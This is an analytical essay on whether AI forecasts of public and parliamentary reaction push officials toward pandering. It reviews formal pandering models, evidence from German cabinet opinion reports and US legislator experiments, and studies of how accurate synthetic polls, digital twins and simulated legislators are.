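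Once voters have at least an even chance of learning whether the first decision was right, doing the popular thing regardless is no longer the best choice for every politician. If voters learn this soon enough, even a politician whose interests oppose the public's will choose the right action to satisfy them. The even-chance threshold matches the calculation above, where an official who is certain of X (r = 1) stops being tempted by a perfect forecast at q = 0.5.

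Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials should make decisions when the public knows little about the right answer, when finding it is expensive, and when results are slow to appear. They would also give these officials decisions in which a majority is likely to seriously harm a minority, such as the vote on the cemetery. They would leave the most important decisions to elected politicians or referendums, partly because a politician who wants to be remembered for a great decision is less likely to pander when making it.

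Maskin and Tirole also consider an official who must pay to find out which action is best. A judge gains from knowing only when the popular action is wrong, and will pay if that gain, multiplied by its probability 1 − p, exceeds the cost. A politician who would lose office by acting on the finding has less reason to pay for it. But if politicians are unsure what the public believes, those who badly want office will pay for polls, spending that Maskin and Tirole call "socially wasteful in our model".

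Pandering is the closest that the classic models come to the worry about AI forecasts, but the parallel is weaker than it looks. Maskin and Tirole point out that they assumed learning the public's beliefs doesn't help identify the best action, which perhaps exaggerates the case against elected politicians. In the choice between two vaccines, for example, the better option depended on what parents would accept. AI also makes evidence on merit easier to find, so its effect depends on whether officials do more research on merit or on political reception.

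Shielding also keeps a judge in office when the judge's interests oppose the public's. There are milder remedies. Maskin and Tirole suggest independent evaluators, who would raise q by telling voters sooner whether a decision was right. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models a legislature whose members share private evidence before choosing a policy. Members may misrepresent their evidence to steer colleagues towards the popular option, but the temptation weakens as the group grows, because each member gets less of the credit. That result requires private deliberation, which makes it harder for voters to judge members in other ways.

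Divisive issues may need the most protection against pandering. Morelli and Van Weelden, in *Ideology and Information in Policymaking*, find that politicians are more likely to pander on them than on issues where only a small minority dissents. If almost everyone wants a policy, voters can guess that a politician who opposes it knows something they don't. If 45% of voters oppose it, the other 55% may suspect that the politician shares the minority's preferences.

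### Presidents' budgets

In 2004, Canes-Wrone and Shotts tested some of these ideas on 235 budget issues on which US presidents had acted between 1972 and 1999 and polls had recorded what the public wanted. According to Newswise's account of the study, the president and the public agreed 51% of the time. They agreed more than 90% of the time on health, crime and Social Security, the federal pension programme, but only 32% of the time on defence spending and foreign aid.

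Presidents followed public opinion more closely when an election was near. At those times, presidents with middling approval were the most likely to take the popular position. The likelihood rose as approval increased up to 50%, and fell as approval increased beyond 60%. This roughly matches the 2001 model, which predicts pandering in close races and more independence when approval is very high or very low. When the election was distant, approval made no difference to whether presidents took the popular position.

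The pattern is good evidence that elections affect how closely presidents follow opinion, but weaker evidence of pandering, because the data don't include what presidents privately believed. A president who increases spending on crime may agree with the public that it is needed. The period also covers only six presidents, so the findings on approval near an election are based on few campaigns.

Differences between issues complicate the lesson about slow results. Voters encounter health and crime in daily life, and Shotts calls such matters "doorstep issues". That familiarity does not necessarily leave less room for pandering, because people can notice a cut to health spending immediately and still be unable to tell for years whether it did any harm. The temptation to pander is probably greatest when voters clearly see the choice but have trouble judging its consequences. On foreign aid, many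 voters may notice neither the choice nor its consequences.

### Officials with convictions and voters with knowledge

The calculation above assumed that the official cares only about re-election, but most officials also care about policy. Choosing X over Y raises the chance of a right decision by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. With q = 0.4 and a 90% reliable forecast, choosing Y raises the chance of re-election by 16 points. The official will therefore pander only if staying in office is worth more than five times as much to them as getting this decision right. If voters have no chance of seeing the results in time, Y's electoral advantage rises to 80 points, and the official will pander if staying in office is worth more to them than getting the decision right.

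Most officials would probably have some decisions on each side of that line. They may resist the forecast on the issue that brought them into politics and follow it on many smaller ones. Cheap forecasts add most on small decisions, because nobody would have commissioned a poll on them. Civil servants do not stand for election, but Gersen and Stephenson expect similar pandering from subordinates who want a superior to think them competent.

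Voters may also know better than the official. Suppose the official's own evidence makes X 90% likely to be right, and the public, judging independently, is right 75% of the time on such questions. An official who learns that the public prefers Y should lower their confidence in X from 90% to 75%. If the public is right more than 90% of the time, the official should switch to Y, and switching would be good judgement. *Candidate Opinion versus Voter Opinion* presents a model in which voters' information matters much more than candidates' for good outcomes, even when each candidate is much better informed than each voter. In a related model, *Polarization and Pandering in Common Interest Elections*, candidates can pander to voters' premature opinions, yet in large elections the majority settles on whichever platform is better. A forecast of those premature opinions could lead a candidate to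 reject a position that would have won.

Repeated elections may also remove bad politicians eventually. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) shows that voters who keep replacing poor performers can always end up with good long-run outcomes, and under some conditions are bound to settle on a good politician. But the bad politicians in that model shirk, and voters can observe their performance. Panderers are harder to remove this way, because voters who cannot see a policy's results will reward them for choosing the popular option.

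*Voter attention and electoral accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch, 2023), which began as another chapter of the thesis, models voters who decide whether to spend effort finding out how a policy turned out. When finding out takes moderate effort, they generally look harder after an unpopular choice than after a popular one. This can make politicians more honest, because voters are more likely to learn that an unpopular policy succeeded, but it can also lead a strong incumbent to choose the popular option to avoid scrutiny.

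Suppose an incumbent is so far ahead that only a proven failure would lose them the election, and is again 90% sure that X, the unpopular policy, is better than Y, the popular one. If voters have a 40% chance of learning the results of either policy, X gives a 96% chance of re-election and Y gives 64%, so the incumbent chooses X despite its unpopularity. If voters have a 60% chance of learning the results of X but only a 5% chance for Y, X gives 94% and Y gives 95.5%. The incumbent then has a slight reason to choose Y, the policy they think is wrong, because voters are unlikely to learn its results.

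Politicians can also exploit predictable shifts in public attention, according to evidence surveyed in *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024). An official who knew that a major sports tournament would fill the news next month could announce an unpopular policy then, without having to pander or persuade anyone. Voters would be equally unlikely to notice a sound speed limit or a favour to a donor.

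## How officials respond when told what people think

A government that wins every vote in Parliament may have obedient MPs, or it may propose only what its MPs will accept. The voting record looks the same in both cases. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had called the second possibility the rule of anticipated reactions since the 1930s, and he devoted a chapter to it in *Man and His Government* (1963). People influence an official who expects them to react badly and acts to avoid it, even if they make no order or threat. Parliament could therefore influence speed limits mainly by deterring ministers from proposing limits they expect MPs to oppose.

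This kind of influence depends on what the official believes. An official who wrongly expects MPs to rebel over the 20mph limit will drop it as quickly as one who is right to expect a rebellion. The official's mistaken belief about MPs then stops a policy they would have voted for.

Researchers can compare what officials do after learning something new about public opinion with what officials do who haven't learned it. This directly tests the first premise of the worry, that officials shift towards the options a forecast favours, although nobody can count the proposals that officials never made.

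### Opinion reports to the German cabinet

The best evidence on ministers comes from the classified opinion research of Germany's Federal Press Office. Malte Spitz, a Green politician, used a lawsuit under the country's freedom of information law to make the office open it. The office allowed copying only by hand, so Spitz and a team of journalists copied more than 10,000 pages from 125 reports written between 2009 and 2013. The reports were addressed directly to Chancellor Angela Merkel, began with a two-page summary, and also went to the rest of the cabinet.

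Hager and Hilbig, in *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?* (2020), compared the reports with more than 20,000 speeches, press releases and articles by cabinet members. Ministers and the public may agree because both are reacting to the same news, so Hager and Hilbig compared documents published just before a report reached the cabinet with documents on the same topic published just after, within about three weeks either way. The delivery date depended largely on how long the tendering and fieldwork took, so whether a speech came before or after delivery was close to random. Reports did not cluster before state elections or sittings of parliament.

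After a report arrived, ministers' language became more similar to the report's. Cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are, rose by 0.014 from an average of about 0.13. Ministers plan speeches months ahead, so they could hardly replace a speech on the economy with one on culture, but they could talk less about growth and more about tax.

To see whether positions changed too, research assistants scored a sample of documents from −3, for strong disagreement with the opinion in the report, to +3, for strong agreement. They did not know which documents came after the report. Agreement rose by 0.2 points (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.34), equivalent to one document in five moving up one point. The estimate comes from only 214 pairs of documents and reports.

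An example from Hager and Hilbig shows how little a change of position might involve. One report said Germans were "particularly worried about rising energy prices", and six days later a government press release said that Merkel sympathised with citizens' concerns about electricity prices. The statement committed the government to nothing. Ministers can express sympathy without changing energy policy, so a shift in speeches is weak evidence of a shift in policy. The change in wording was also smaller when Hager and Hilbig looked at longer periods, which suggests that ministers soon moved on.

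Positions moved detectably only on topics with little news coverage. Hager and Hilbig suggest that a minister who changes sides on a prominent topic such as migration looks opportunistic, while few people notice a change on culture. But the estimated shifts were 0.19 points on the less-covered topics and 0.13 on the prominent ones, and the second estimate is so uncertain that the true effects could easily be equal, so the result doesn't show that ministers hold firm on prominent topics.

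Outside events could also explain the whole pattern. Most reports reached the chancellor within days of the last interviews, so an event that worried the public might have prompted ministers to speak about it anyway. If so, opposition politicians, who never saw the reports, should have changed their speeches as well. Hager and Hilbig found no significant change in the opposition's wording, which is evidence against this explanation. But once they controlled for other features of the speeches, the opposition's estimated shift was still about half the size of the ministers', and the check did not cover positions.

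Governments also decide what to ask. Durovic and Schnatterer (2026), in *Why governments want to learn about citizens' preferences*, object that researchers often treat polls as outside information, even when ministers commissioned them. They studied every survey question the German government commissioned from 2013 to 2021. The government asked more about its own priorities in its first three months in office, and more about voters' main concerns as an election approached. Hager and Hilbig's comparison of dates largely answers the objection for the weeks around a report, but their finding still applies only to subjects on which the government wanted to know public opinion. Parlex is similarly limited to the questions officials think to ask.

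### Telling legislators before they vote

Votes are better evidence than speeches of how officials respond. In the summer of 2008, the governor of New Mexico called a special legislative session to consider spending proposals, including a one-time tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Because they were chosen at random, differences in character or party are unlikely to explain the result, though a single state legislature is a small sample.

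Legislators talk to each other, so some who received nothing may have heard the results from a colleague. That would have made the two halves more alike and hidden part of the effect. Coppock (2014) reanalysed the experiment in *Information Spillovers* and estimated that the total effect was twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. In 2016 he corrected a coding error that had made all legislators look equally close in ideology. The doubled estimate was a product of that error, and after the correction there was no longer sufficient evidence that the information had spread.

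The experiment changed how some legislators voted, but there is no sign that it changed the law. According to Vote Smart, which records legislators' votes, the rebate passed the state's House by 51 to 16, so 18 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

It is also unclear whether the legislators voted better or worse. Suppose a legislator thinks the rebate is wasteful but votes for it after learning that 70% of the district wants it. The legislator may have taken the figure as evidence that households were struggling and come to think better of the rebate, felt a duty as a delegate to follow the district's wishes, or feared losing the seat. The vote was pandering only if the legislator still thought the rebate was wasteful, and even then the district may have been right about it.

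An experiment could distinguish these cases. Legislators would rank the options by merit, then rank them again after a random half of the legislators had seen the poll. If the poll changed their votes but not their rankings, that would be good evidence of pandering. Independent experts could also rank the options, to show whether the legislators had moved towards or away from sounder policies.

### The legislators who didn't look

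Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered similar information to 2,346 state legislators and got a very different result. They estimated opinion in each district on eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers, and built an online dashboard called District Pulse to display it. They worked with a design firm that had political clients, tested the site on legislators and staff, sent three rounds of emails and followed up by telephone. The share of legislators who looked at the dashboard was 11% in the first of two field experiments and 2.3% in the second.

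Kalla and Porter found no evidence that the legislators who looked at the dashboards learned anything from them. In the first experiment, each dashboard covered four of the eight issues, chosen at random. Some legislators saw figures for their own district, and others saw only figures for a large region of the country, which would be little help in judging their constituents' views. In a survey at least two weeks later, the legislators guessed their district's opinion on all eight issues.

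| What the legislator saw on an issue | Average error in guessing district support | Personal view matched district majority | Would vote with district majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| District figures | 17.5 points | 79% | 81% |
| Regional figures only | 15.8 points | 83% | 83% |
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 79% | 82% |

None of the differences between the rows is statistically significant. However, only about 60 people, 22% of those who had looked at the dashboard, answered the survey. With so few responses, Kalla and Porter could not rule out that the district figures had cut the average error by as much as six points, or about a third. The legislators may also have understood the figures but forgotten them by the time the survey came.

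The last two columns offer some evidence about pandering, although Kalla and Porter designed the survey for another purpose. If many legislators voted against their own views to please their districts, their votes should match district opinion much more often than their personal views do. The gap is two or three points at most. But the votes were hypothetical, and legislators who pander have an obvious reason to claim that they sincerely hold their districts' views.

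New Mexico's legislators may have responded, when most others did not look at the results, because theirs came just before a real decision, on a rebate that few of them probably had strong views about. District Pulse covered some of the most familiar disputes in American politics when no vote was coming up, and legislators had to log in to see it. Kalla and Porter suggest that officials may resist factual information, but officials may also just ignore another email. Two-thirds of the legislators in the survey said that, if they had polling information, they would be more likely to follow constituents' preferences than to try to change them.

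A civil servant who opens Parlex to work on a bill is closer to the New Mexico case, because they get the information when they have something to decide. They have also chosen to ask for it. The low interest in District Pulse is therefore only weak evidence that officials won't rely on AI forecasts, but it is a good reason to doubt that a department can correct its officials' mistakes by putting a dashboard online.

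In ordinary votes, legislators' own convictions seem to matter more than their constituents' wishes. Matsusaka (2025) finds that when a legislator's ideology conflicted with citizens' preferences, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Legislators were no more likely to vote with their constituents if they represented competitive districts, faced no term limit, or received heavy media coverage. Based on the pandering models, we would expect more agreement at least in the competitive districts.

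That is strong evidence against the view that legislators follow every poll. It is weaker evidence about officials who drop options early, because legislators hold roll-call votes only on bills that someone has decided to propose. Friedrich's rule may also have affected what went into the bill. Legislators who follow ideology are not necessarily following the evidence on merit, either. One who opposes every tax cut on principle may ignore an economist's report as readily as a poll.

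### Polls as a guide to wording

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that politicians use polls less to choose policies than to find words that will win support for policies they have already chosen. They called this "crafted talk" and argued that it helps politicians avoid changing a policy to suit the public. Their main cases were President Bill Clinton's failed health care reform and the Contract with America, the programme on which Newt Gingrich led the Republicans in the 1994 congressional elections.

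The German evidence is consistent with crafted talk. On prominent topics, Hager and Hilbig found that ministers' language moved closer to the reports while their positions did not detectably change. Their estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter, and ministers might use the public's vocabulary because they have started to share its concerns. Still, a reader who saw only the speeches could easily mistake more persuasive wording for a change of policy.

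Modern governments use polls both to choose policies and to decide how to present them. *Government polling in times of crises* (Schnatterer and Durovic, 2025) describes how a government can poll early to find the "red lines" that would provoke a backlash and to try out arguments. Later it can test parts of a policy and ways of framing it, and after the policy takes effect it can ask how people have received it. Polling on red lines can lead ministers to rule out an option, while polling on framing changes only how they present it. GovTech's Echo, which reviews draft announcements, mainly helps with presentation, while Parlex can help with either.

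If officials mostly use forecasts for wording, the worry about merit is smaller but remains. An official who has chosen the best option serves the public by learning how to explain it. But the same forecast will also help an official win support for a bad option, perhaps by showing which drawbacks to leave out. The quality of the decision then depends on the merit assessment made before the forecast, and on whether anyone outside the department can see that assessment.

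Politicians can sometimes change opinion by explaining themselves. In field experiments for *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who wrote to constituents they disagreed with on an issue. The letters moved constituents significantly towards the legislator's position. A forecast based on opinion before the letter arrives would therefore overstate the opposition a determined legislator has to face. Anyone who thinks the legislator is wrong should worry that the letters can be this persuasive.

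Cost has so far limited how much polling governments can do. The German press office spent an average of two million euros a year on about 150 surveys, or roughly €13,000 each, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, commissioned 300 polls in less than four years. Schnatterer and Durovic point out that governments have to choose which issues to poll on, and tend to choose those they can act on or the public considers important. AI forecasts could cover the small decisions that polls miss. If ministers change position more easily on obscure topics, as Hager and Hilbig suspect, opinion data is most likely to affect those decisions.

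### How badly officials guess

The best argument for reception forecasts is that officials already make their own, and do it badly. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used surveys in which 3,765 American politicians estimated their constituents' views on nine issues. In both 2012 and 2014, state politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. A Democrat who wanted a liberal policy might therefore have held back, wrongly believing that most constituents opposed it.

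Kalla and Porter's survey supports the same conclusion. Legislators who had seen nothing about an issue misjudged their district's support by an average of 18 percentage points. Suppose 60% of a district supports a policy, and legislators' guesses scatter around that figure in a bell curve with an average error of 18 points. About a third of the legislators would believe that most of their constituents opposed the policy. If legislators believed a forecast that cut their average error to 10 points, that share would fall to about a fifth.

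The legislators' real errors may be somewhat smaller. Few polls interview enough people to measure opinion in a single state legislative district, so Kalla and Porter estimated it with a statistical model that combines national survey answers with facts about each district's population. Error in the model may explain some of an 18-point gap between a legislator's guess and the estimate, though it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

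Later research has complicated the finding that officials overestimate how conservative the public is. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Alexander Furnas agreed that studies of elected politicians and congressional staff had tended to find this bias. Furnas studied unelected people, including government officials, lobbyists and media figures, and found instead that they all assume public opinion is closer to their own views than it is, according to the Niskanen Center's summary. Schnatterer and Durovic also cite work by Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues showing that policymakers' accuracy depends on the issue.

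The two biases have opposite implications for the hopeful case. If a liberal politician overestimates how conservative the district is, an accurate forecast will show more support than expected for the policies that politician prefers. But officials who assume that the public agrees with them will overestimate support for their favourite options. An accurate forecast will then show less support than they expected, and may discourage them from the option they think best. Since the main users of tools like Parlex are civil servants, Furnas's finding is probably more relevant.

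The evidence also doesn't show how sure officials are of their guesses. In the pandering models, a forecast helps most when an official is confidently wrong about what the public wants, and does the most harm when the official has no idea. A survey that asks only for a best guess can't distinguish a legislator who is certain that 40% of the district supports a policy from one who picked the number at random.

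Correcting an official's mistaken belief may not change what they want to do, either. The Niskanen Center also reports work by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimate how many financial difficulties their constituents face, and that correcting this did not change the politicians' opinions. The correction was about constituents' circumstances rather than their views, so it belongs in an assessment of merit. The finding suggests that officials who resist polls may also resist evidence on merit.

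### An order about what to call prisoners

Officials who have no forecast of public opinion may guess at it, as happened with British prisons in 2022. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes the opening that March of Five Wells, a new prison in England where staff called the people they held "residents" as part of an effort to rehabilitate them. The following month, the Ministry of Justice told prison staff across England and Wales to stop using "residents" and terms such as "service users" and "clients", and to stop calling cells "rooms". Government sources presented the order as an end to "woke" language and argued that softer terms had damaged public confidence in the justice system.

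Gilbert, who used to run the Incubator for AI, found no polling that asked the public what prisoners should be called. The ministry may have had private research, or ministers may have disliked the word and cited public confidence as a respectable reason. But if Gilbert is right, the ministry changed its staff's practice to satisfy an opinion that nobody had established the public held, which suggests that Friedrich's rule applies even when officials have only imagined the public's view.

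The ministry also seems to have ignored evidence on the order's merits. Researchers have studied the effects of labelling offenders since the 1960s, but Gilbert presumes that the decision-makers had not read their work. That research gives only uneven support to the classic claim that calling someone a criminal makes them one. It better supports a narrower claim, that negative labels make other people expect the person to reoffend. People who feel stigmatised are also more likely to return to crime after release. Gilbert found no clean causal study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending, so she does not claim that the order increased it. She argues that officials should have weighed this research openly before deciding.

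If a poll or an AI forecast had shown that few people cared what prison staff called prisoners, ministers would have needed a better reason to issue the order. If it had shown that most people preferred "prisoner", the concern about public confidence would have had some basis, but the ministry would still have had to ask whether the change could make prisoners more likely to reoffend.

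## How accurate AI forecasts of political reception are

The Ministry of Justice could have asked a language model what the public wanted prison staff to call prisoners and had an answer within minutes. The answer would have helped only if it resembled what real people think. Researchers can check for that resemblance by asking the same questions of real people and of respondents simulated by a model.

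One of the most detailed comparisons comes from Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in finding that simulations fail. But in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could, after three simpler attempts had mostly gone badly. They published a full example of their prompt and the error on every question, so readers can judge whether the test was fair.

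### How to build a synthetic poll

Morris and colleagues began with the anonymised records of 1,000 adult citizens from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each record gave a real combination of age, sex, race, education, income and location. The team added facts about the local area, such as how residents voted in 2020.

The census records contain nothing about politics, so the team estimated each person's attitudes statistically. They used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to model how party, ideology, past vote, personal finances and choice of news source vary with demographics and place, then used the models to fill in these details for the 1,000 profiles. For example, they assigned one middle-aged man in South Carolina the traits of a very liberal independent who had not voted in 2024 and got his news from television.

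Next, the pollsters gave each profile to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, and asked how likely such a person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. For one profile, the model might give a 65% chance of approving of President Trump, a 30% chance of disapproving and a 5% chance of not knowing. In the prompt, the pollsters told the model to predict many more "don't know" answers on obscure policies than on famous politicians, so part of the forecast came from their own experience.

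Finally, they weighted the profiles, as pollsters do with real respondents. If the sample has too few young people, each young profile counts for more, until the totals match the census and known party shares. The forecast share for an answer is

Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of profile i and pᵢ is the probability the model gave that answer for it.

### Where the synthetic poll failed

The forecasts differed from Verasight's real survey results by an average of 6.6 percentage points per answer option. The error varied widely between questions, as this selection shows.

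| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 4.1 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Single-payer healthcare | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 |

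The first two results are about as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people. But pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, and a person's party, ideology and past vote nearly determine their answer. The strike on Venezuela happened after the model's training data ended.

An issue's familiarity doesn't fully explain how accurate the forecasts are. Deportation is one of the best-known issues in American politics, and the forecast was still off by 9.2 points. The figures also make forecasts look more accurate than they are on questions with many answer options. If a model puts "strongly support" and "somewhat support" each four points too low, it underestimates total support by eight points.

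Still, forecasts are likely to be least accurate for new proposals, which is where officials most want them. A new proposal has no polling history, people's party may not determine what they think of it, and it may respond to events that aren't in the model's training data. In Verasight's first and crudest study, the model was wrong about whether more people supported or opposed limiting local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes.

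Suppose 55% of the public supports a policy, and forecasts of that figure scatter around it in a bell curve. If the average error is 2 points, about 2% of forecasts would wrongly put support below 50%. That share would rise to 27% with an average error of 6.6 points and 38% with an average error of 12.8 points.

However, even a forecast that is off by 13 points might improve on officials' own guesses. The state legislators whom Kalla and Porter surveyed misjudged support in their districts by about 18 points. The comparison is rough, because opinion in a small district is harder to estimate than national opinion. Verasight's forecasts were also less accurate for subgroups than for the country as a whole, with average errors of 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents.

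Within each party, the simulated answers were too close to an even split. Simulated Republicans were not conservative enough and simulated Democrats were not liberal enough, and these errors partly cancelled out in the national total. The forecast would be least reliable for a minister who wanted to know how their own party's voters would react.

A larger simulated sample would not help much. In a real poll, interviewing more people reduces the error from chance, but when Morris and colleagues went from 500 profiles to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because the extra profiles repeated the same mistakes. Adding a second company's model made almost no difference. Adding current news usually made the forecasts worse, because the model treated a summary of national opinion as an instruction and the simulated answers became more alike. Asking the model to reason step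 by step about each person cut the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

### Does more information about each person help?

Verasight's profiles were fairly thin, and a model that knew more about real individuals might imitate them better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) provide the most favourable evidence for this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their life stories and their views on society, for roughly two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, and repeated them two weeks later.

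The researchers then asked the model to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, as each participant would. They withheld the participant's own answer to each question.

| Method | Answers that matched the participant's |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
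| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer when asked a question again, so 79.5% is a more sensible target for a simulation than 100%. The best of these simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that target and the baseline accuracy from always choosing the most common answer. Demographics alone barely improved on the baseline, which is a reason to be wary of any product that invents citizens from an age, a job and an income.

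Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They built AI twins of real Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20, which means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. Correlations were lower on political subjects.

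The two studies partly measure different things. A simulation can match many answers by choosing common ones, but a correlation shows whether the simulation can tell people apart. The studies also used different information. More than half of the questions behind Peng and colleagues' twins came from personality tests, and many of the rest measured reasoning or attitudes to money. A person's score for conscientiousness does little to predict their view of hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues asked participants directly about society, and the General Social Survey covers similar long-standing attitudes. An official with a new proposal may be closer to the situation Peng and colleagues studied.

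Officials mostly need to know the average reaction, not each person's. The twins also did poorly at predicting averages, missing the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking just ten people.

Some of the twins' errors were also consistently in one direction. They were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare, more favourable to regulating fees and surcharges, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. A department that tested a health levy on them would probably get an overly optimistic forecast. Simulated publics can therefore make a policy look safer than it is, as well as discourage officials from pursuing sound ones.

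*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave models the background and earlier answers of Dutch survey participants and asked them to predict the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. On the main set of questions, the best version matched 54% of individual answers, against 48% for a model that knew nothing about the person. The best version was considerably better at reproducing the distribution of a whole group's answers, especially on family, religion, and politics and values, where people's views tend to be stable.

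The simulations were most accurate when nearly everyone gave the same answer and when there were few answers to choose from, and least accurate when opinion varied or a person's views were unusual. So forecasts are less likely to be right about divisive proposals, where officials need them more, than about proposals almost everyone likes.

Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments on both participants and their simulations. Simulations that included interviews and surveys typically produced effects about five times too large, and those based on demographics alone about eight times. The simulations were good at ranking the effects by size, though there were only five. If the same holds for government announcements, tools such as Echo could help an officer choose the better of two drafts while greatly exaggerating how much the choice matters.

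### Simulated conversations and missing outliers

*Fake Plastic Voters*, by Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, considers when political parties could reasonably replace focus groups with simulations. In a focus group, people respond to each other as well as to the question. The paper's advice depends first on the party's purpose. If a party wants to see how people form opinions by talking, the paper recommends always using real people, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and lose minority views.

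A simulation may be good enough if the party only wants to compare messages or check a plan for weaknesses, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how firmly the simulation is based on data about real voters. An invented persona might do for an internal brainstorm. A decision that would be hard to reverse requires consulting real people, whatever the simulation has shown. Novelli and colleagues reasoned from known failures to these rules, and did not test whether parties that follow them make better decisions.

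They also warn of "results shopping", in which someone keeps commissioning simulations until one gives the result they want. A party can do this with real focus groups too, but each new group takes time and money. An official who runs ten simulations can circulate the most favorable result to make a weak policy look popular, or the least favorable to defeat a rival's proposal.

In an interview for Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli said that language models imitate average behaviour well but often miss outliers, who can change other people's minds. Outliers can also matter when judging a proposal's merit. Perhaps only one resident in a thousand would notice that a bus lane cuts off the only level route to a clinic, and a simulation that gets the average right could easily leave that resident out.

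A good test of a simulation must therefore measure the spread of opinion. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes one in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. The tester gives the model a description of a real group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and the group's answers to some earlier questions. The model then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question, and the tester compares the prediction with the group's real answers. If 55% of a group supports a policy, a model that predicts 100% support gets the majority right but still scores badly.

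The framework also checks whether a model is equally accurate for different groups and whether it improves when given more information about them. The project has explained the method but has not reported scores with it, so buyers can use it to test a product, but it doesn't yet show that any product works. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as representative enough, as eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out. A department could set its own standard by deciding how large an error would change its decision.

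### Predicting how legislators vote

Legislators should be easier to forecast than most citizens because they leave a much better public record. In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) simulated members of the US House of Representatives by giving a language model a profile of each one, including party, committees, facts about the district, bills sponsored and 20 past votes. The model considered each bill as a trustee, as a delegate and as a follower of the party's leaders, then chose a vote. It voted first for party leaders and members closely involved with the bill, and was shown those votes before voting for everyone else.

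*Digital Pantheon* (2026), a paper on simulating coalition talks, reports a method that predicted 91.8% of votes correctly. High accuracy is easy to reach when most members follow their party. In a chamber of 650 where the governing party has 340 seats, the government loses a vote on a bill by 326 to 324 if 16 of its members side with the opposition. Someone who had predicted that every member would follow the party line would be right about 634 members, or 97.5%, but would miss the 16 a minister needs to know about and wrongly predict that the bill would pass.

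*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) predicted 27,770 individual decisions, about 77% of them in favour, across 47 important votes in 2024. Its best simulation had a weighted F1 score of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting a vote in favour. This score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false predictions and missed votes. The best simulation also predicted each political group's majority position correctly 86% of the time.

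This is a real improvement, but the model's prompt included the speeches that the groups' representatives made just before each vote, with names removed, and an official planning a bill would not have these. Even with the speeches, the model predicted too many votes in favour, almost never predicted an abstention, and was least accurate for groups on the far left and right. An official who relied on it would tend to underestimate the opposition.

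Scores were lower in a later test. *Enhancing LLMs in Predictive Political QA with Semi-Structured Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on another set of roll-call votes, using a version of the F1 score that weights yes and no votes equally, however common each is. Li and colleagues' method scored at most 44 out of 100. The new method, which adds a summary of each member's stance and information about who votes with whom, reached 56. All these tests used small models, which probably explains part of the gap between these scores and the 91.8% figure. Larger models may do much better, but that figure clearly doesn't hold for every legislature and model.

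### Why speeches are a weak guide to votes

Parlex looks for clues to MPs' reactions in their speeches and written questions. Under strong party discipline, votes often show what the party has decided, and members can disagree in speeches with milder consequences. In *Estimating Intra-Party Preferences*, Schwarz, Traber and Benoit (2015) compared 66 votes and 275 speeches by 30 members in a Swiss debate on nuclear energy. The speeches revealed much wider disagreement within parties than the votes did, and the difference was related to opinion in the members' districts. The researchers concluded that legislators "tend to vote with their parties but speak to their constituents".

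An official who read only MPs' speeches would therefore expect rebellions that never happen. Many MPs might complain about a 20mph limit, partly to please drivers in their constituencies, and then vote for it when the whips ask them to.

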